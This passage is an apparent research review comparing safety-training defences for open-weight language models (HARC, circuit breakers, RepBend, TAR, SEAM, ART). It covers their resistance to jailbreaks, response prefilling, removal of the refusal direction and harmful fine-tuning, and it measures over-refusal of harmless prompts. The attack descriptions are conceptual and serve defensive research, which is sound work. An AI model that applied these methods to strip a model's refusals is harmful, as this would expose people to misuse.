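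HARC tries to ensure that a model which recognises harm also refuses. For each harmful training request, it adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's activations align with its harmfulness and refusal directions. The penalty disappears only when both reach the margin m. For harmless requests, a matching penalty keeps both at or below zero. HARC applies these penalties at the end of the request and again to the average over the first 32 tokens of the response. The second set matters because Chua and colleagues found that models often register harm while writing a harmful answer, even when a jailbreak prompt had kept them from registering it in the request.

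They compared HARC with several other methods, including two that also reshape activations. Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful text away from their original values, so the model can't continue the harmful answer. RepBend uses a related loss over more layers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Mean harm score, four jailbreaks | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Under later harmful fine-tuning |
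|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | – |
| Training on refusals | 0.157 | 23.9% | About the same as HARC |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | Back to the original's level within about 160 examples |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | Partial resistance up to about 400 examples |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | Stayed at zero |

According to the appendix in Chua and colleagues' paper, the harm score is the judge's average grade from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But they call it an attack success rate and in one place describe it as a share of responses. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the responses were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every response received a 2, the grade for vague or cautious replies. Readers can compare the scores within the table, but not with the attack success rates elsewhere.

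Before fine-tuning, HARC has the best balance of the methods here, greatly reducing harm while refusing fewer harmless prompts than the original model. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples removed the gain. Chua and colleagues attribute this to HARC changing the activations mainly along two directions, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but leaves an attacker little to reverse. This may be part of the reason, and it is consistent with the better result for circuit breakers. But ordinary refusal training, which has no such restriction, failed at about the same point. It seems just as likely that harmful examples can easily reverse most safety training, however it works.

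RepBend's perfect record under fine-tuning is misleading because the model refused nearly everything. Before the attack began, it already refused 87.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, and the Qwen version refused all of them. Such a model has almost no helpful behaviour for an attacker to redirect. The comparison may be partly at fault, since Chua and colleagues used their own implementation of RepBend after the official training script failed to run in their software environment.

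Xie and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.44% to 42.84%, and suggest that nonsensical output caused the drop. But their table gives identical maths and general-knowledge scores for Llama-3-8B and Mistral with circuit breakers, which suggests a copying error. Chua and colleagues found that circuit breakers did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's maths score (74.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model). Against prefilling, Xie and colleagues measured ASRs between 0.2% and 5.4% on four models with circuit breakers, about as low as with recovery examples.

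Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist attacks through the prompt and excluded fine-tuning from their threat model, whereas tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safety hard to remove. Their fine-tuning test covers only an attacker with harmful data. Recovery training did far better when models were fine-tuned on harmless tasks than on harmful examples, and the same could be true of HARC and circuit breakers. For a company that screens its customers' data, a more relevant experiment would be to fine-tune the models on harmless tasks and then repeat the four jailbreaks and a prefill.

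## TAR and SEAM: tamper-resistant models under prefilling

HARC made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, but brief fine-tuning on harmful data removed the gain. Tamper-resistant training instead prepares a model, before release, for attackers who download the weights and try to remove its refusals by fine-tuning. But anyone who has the weights can also write the start of the model's responses, called prefilling, which takes much less effort than fine-tuning. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two prominent tamper-resistant methods, TAR and SEAM, against prefilling.

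Their main experiments use models trained with TAR or SEAM that no user has fine-tuned since. The results therefore show whether protection against fine-tuning also helps against other attacks, but not how such a model would respond to a prefill after a user had fine-tuned it on a task.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The method repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the real model so that the next copy will end up safer. It minimises

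λ₁ · E[L_safe(θ + Δ)] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, Δ is the change that a simulated attack makes to them, and E is an average over attacks. In the version for refusals, L_safe is a DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. L_keep holds the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless text. Differentiating through a whole attack would take too much computation, so TAR treats Δ as a constant. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the unattacked ones.

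TAR did much better at withholding knowledge than at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to fail multiple-choice questions on expert-level biology related to weapons. Its accuracy averaged 35.2% after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The version trained to preserve refusals had an average ASR of 63.9% after five fine-tuning attacks, only 8.6 points below the ordinary model's 72.5%. It also scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

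The refusal experiment is one of the few in this literature to use jailbreak prompts after fine-tuning, although it took them from a fixed HarmBench set and did not adapt them to each model. Circuit breakers had an attack success rate of 84.8%, higher than with no extra defence. Tamirisa and colleagues state that their threat model covers only attackers who fine-tune, and suggest defending against jailbreaks and tampering together as future work.

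### SEAM: making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, which tries to make a successful attack worthless by training the model so that learning from harmful data makes it worse at everything else.

SEAM adds to its training loss the cosine similarity between g_h, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b, the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. This pushes the two gradients in opposite directions, so that fine-tuning on harmful data raises the loss on harmless data. A small fine-tuning step on harmful data with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_h, which changes the harmless loss by about −η (g_h · g_b). If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.5, each step raises the harmless loss by about 0.5η. If the cosine were zero, the step would not change the harmless loss to first order.

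Of two further terms, one makes harmful answers less probable and the other trains the model to refuse. Because harmful answers start out less probable, an attacker needs more steps to reach a harmful model, and each extra step does more damage.

In one test, Wang, Zhu and Wang left half of the harm categories out of SEAM's training and then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the omitted ones. The original model's harmfulness score rose from 5.0% to between 27.1% and 79.6%, depending on the learning rate. SEAM's score reached 11.7% at the lowest rate and was at most 1.5% at the others. At the highest rate, SEAM's harmfulness score was 0.0%, but the model no longer worked, and its average score on general benchmarks fell from 50.9% to 26.6%.

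They also fine-tuned SEAM on 2,000 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts. Afterwards it refused 98% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 8% of the safe ones. The original model, after the same training, refused 90% and 14%. This is encouraging evidence that SEAM can survive ordinary use, but the XSTest prompts are direct requests, so they don't test jailbreaks or prefilling.

### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

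Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They simulated shorter attacks for TAR than Tamirisa and colleagues did (4 to 16 steps instead of 64) and used different data for SEAM, so the published versions might behave somewhat differently. They prefilled every response with the same short, generic phrase of agreement.

Their other attack, abliteration, edits the model to remove the refusal direction. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured with HarmBench's judge model.

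| Requests and model | Direct | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails: original | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails: SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails: TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench: original | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench: SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench: TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench: original | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
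| HarmBench: SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench: TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

The paper's abstract reports that two attacks, prefilling and removing the refusal direction, raise the ASR from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. That range comes mainly from removing the refusal direction. With prefilling alone, the protected models had ASRs between 2% and 34%, and on BeaverTails the prefill changed the ASR of each 8B model by only four points. The abstract could easily give the impression that a few fixed words had defeated both TAR and SEAM.

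Prefilling SEAM with a phrase of agreement raised its ASR only from 2% to 6%. If its refusals depended entirely on the opening words, the increase should have been much larger. This is evidence that some preserved refusals depend on more than the first few tokens.

However, the original model also resisted this prefill, with an ASR of 10% to 20%. In the J-Anchor experiments, a different short prefill succeeded about two thirds of the time on the same model. The requests and judges differed, but a gap this large suggests that Kuo and colleagues chose an unusually weak prefill. Until someone tests TAR and SEAM with prefills that name the subject or contain part of a harmful answer, their resistance could be what Llama-3.1-8B already had to generic phrases.

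Some of SEAM's improvement may be limited to the opening of its responses. On HarmBench, SEAM's ASR on direct requests is 1%, compared with 7% for the original model, but under prefilling the two are nearly equal, at 10% and 11%. On BeaverTails, SEAM keeps a clear advantage under prefilling.

Removing the refusal direction has a much larger effect and shows a different weakness. It tests whether refusal depends on a single internal signal, at any point in the response. SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B can usually return to refusing after a generic opening, but it answers most harmful requests once the direction is removed. A model's ability to refuse can therefore extend well past the first tokens and still be easy to disable.

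### Smaller models and other families

Smaller models were more vulnerable to the prefill, at least with SEAM and without protection. These are the results on BeaverTails for the 1B and 3B Llama models:

| Model | Direct | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1B | 15% | 30% | 68% | 80% |
| Original, 3B | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| SEAM, 1B | 5% | 14% | 38% | 61% |
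| SEAM, 3B | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| TAR, 1B | 4% | 3% | 16% | 11% |
| TAR, 3B | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |

At 3B, the prefill raised SEAM's ASR from 3% to 20%. Combining the attacks raised it to 80%, well above the 53% expected if the two attacks succeeded independently. Perhaps the edited model often still opens with a refusal, which the prefill skips, but has lost much of its ability to refuse later in the response.

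Adding the prefill to the edit lowered the attack success rate for the small TAR models, possibly because the combination produced less coherent text, which the judge would count as safe.

Kuo and colleagues also tested models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Gemma families. The Qwen result shows most clearly why testing only direct requests is unreliable. SEAM lowered the model's ASR on direct requests from 30% to 1%, but under prefilling the SEAM model had an ASR of 34%, compared with 27% for the original. The seven-point difference may be noise, but SEAM's large improvement on direct requests disappeared under prefilling. Prefilling was also more effective against this model than removing the refusal direction, which had an ASR of 16%.

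TAR's resistance to removal of the refusal direction varied just as much by model family. The attack success rate was 16% on the small Llama model, 26% on Qwen and 76% on Gemma.

### How far to trust TAR's low scores

TAR looks like the stronger method in most of these results, but some of its figures are hard to interpret. Its ASR on HarmBench was 29% without any attack, about four times that of the original model. On those requests, TAR appears to have damaged the behaviour it was supposed to protect, and the attacks then changed the ASR little.

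TAR also made the model much less capable. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the original. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost almost half of its margin over chance. A model that knows less and follows instructions less well will give fewer usable harmful answers even when it doesn't refuse, so part of TAR's low ASR may come from its lost capability.

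The paper also gives two sets of results for TAR with the refusal direction removed. In the main results, the ASR on the 8B model is 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. A separate comparison of search effort, which should end at the same figures, gives 68% and 77%. In that comparison, five randomly chosen configurations of the attack reached 52% on HarmBench, which is incompatible with 33% for the full search if the model and scoring were the same. Both sets give 26% for BeaverTails, so that figure is safer to cite. If the 77% is correct, TAR is much less resistant to this attack on HarmBench than the main results show.

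### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test applies the same attack to every model, while in an adaptive test the attacker first examines the defended model and adjusts the attack to it, as someone with the weights could. Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that changing details such as the random seed or the fine-tuning data could overturn earlier conclusions about TAR's durability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning, including TAR and SEAM, and found that researchers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks.

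The two attacks that Kuo and colleagues used differ in the same way. Their prefill was fixed, and each request got one attempt. For the removal of the refusal direction, they tried 96 configurations on each 8B model and counted a request as successfully attacked if any of them worked. The number of attempts matters a great deal:

| Configurations tried | SEAM, BeaverTails | SEAM, AdvBench | SEAM, HarmBench |
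|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen at random | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| 20 | 39% | 49% | 56% |
| All 96 | 73% | 96% | 93% |

One random configuration did slightly worse than the one fixed prefill, which had ASRs of 6%, 7% and 10% on the same model. The gap between the two attacks therefore comes partly from comparing 96 attempts with one. But a random configuration understates how strong the attack is, because many configurations may have little effect, and an attacker would look for one that works on most requests. The fairest comparison would be between the best single configuration and the best single prefill, each chosen on requests that aren't used to test it.

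Repetition alone could also raise the score, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 in the survey by Struppek and colleagues. Sending every request 96 times to the unedited model would measure this effect. Repetition probably explains little of the score for SEAM, which almost never answered a direct request, but it could explain more for TAR on HarmBench.

The search also affects the comparison between model sizes, because the smaller models have fewer configurations to try (48 at 1B and 84 at 3B). With the full search, SEAM's ASR on BeaverTails rises steadily with size. With 20 random configurations per model, the trend is less regular, with an ASR of 28% at 1B, 19% at 3B and 39% at 8B.

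### Training against removal of the refusal direction

As a remedy, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction makes harmful answers most probable and makes that edit to a temporary copy of the model. It then changes the real model's weights so that harmful answers become less probable in the copy. ART also trains the unedited model on safe responses. DeepRefusal similarly removes the direction during training, but it teaches the model to refuse without it.

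Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Gemma-3-1B with BeaverTails requests. With the refusal direction removed, ART lowered the attack success rate from 93% to 49% for the original model, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. Under prefilling alone, ART lowered the rate to nearly zero for all three, even though it doesn't train on prefills, possibly because it makes harmful answers less probable at every position.

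Adding ART made the original model and the SEAM model refuse more harmless requests, although it reduced over-refusal for TAR. Some of the improvement under prefilling may therefore come from greater general caution. Even with the kind of attack used in ART's training, about half or more of the harmful requests succeeded, so an attacker who adapted to ART would probably succeed more often.

### Stronger refusal or less harmful knowledge

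Kuo and colleagues conclude from these results that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge rather than relying on refusal. A model learns a lot about dangerous subjects from its original training text. TAR and SEAM make it harder to train the refusals away, but if the knowledge remains, an attacker who finds another way past the refusals can still get at it.

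The experiments support the first half of this argument. The edited SEAM model gave harmful answers without any new training, so it must still have had the ability to produce them. But Kuo and colleagues did not attack a model whose knowledge had been removed, so they don't show that removal would work better. TAR's knowledge experiments offer some indirect support for removal, since the low accuracy on weapons-related questions survived fine-tuning much better than the refusals did. However, accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average, and low scores on multiple-choice questions don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

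*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* suggests the alternative of leaving the knowledge in place and disabling the mechanism that turns it into harmful answers. The researchers scored each weight by how much it contributed to harmful answers, excluded weights that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models.

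The edited models usually returned to refusing after a harmful prefill. When the researchers also disabled refusal, harmful requests often produced incoherent text instead of a usable answer. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, which suggests that most of the knowledge remained. This is evidence that a model can withstand both prefilling and the loss of refusal without having that knowledge removed.

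Some of the protection also survived harmless fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the edited Llama model had a mean StrongREJECT score of 0.036 on direct requests, compared with 0.300 for the unedited model after the same training. The benefit was much smaller for the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.153 with the edit and 0.224 without it.

The argument of Kuo and colleagues is strongest on harmful fine-tuning. Training on only 30 harmful examples largely restored the edited models' ability to produce harmful answers, although some of these answers imitated the form of harmful instructions without useful content. An attacker who holds the weights could therefore undo the edit with little data. If a company runs the model and screens its customers' training data, that attack is harder, and disabling harmful generation might be enough. But the edited models also refused more harmless requests,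 including some for financial advice, and the researchers describe their results as insight rather than a defence ready for use.

Which approach is feasible may also depend on the harm. Help with a biological weapon requires specialised facts, which a developer could try to remove. A threatening message or a fraudulent email requires little beyond the ability to write, which any developer would want to keep. The pruning experiments suggest that harmful uses of such general abilities can still be partly separated from harmless ones. For example, removing weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech. The same method could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.
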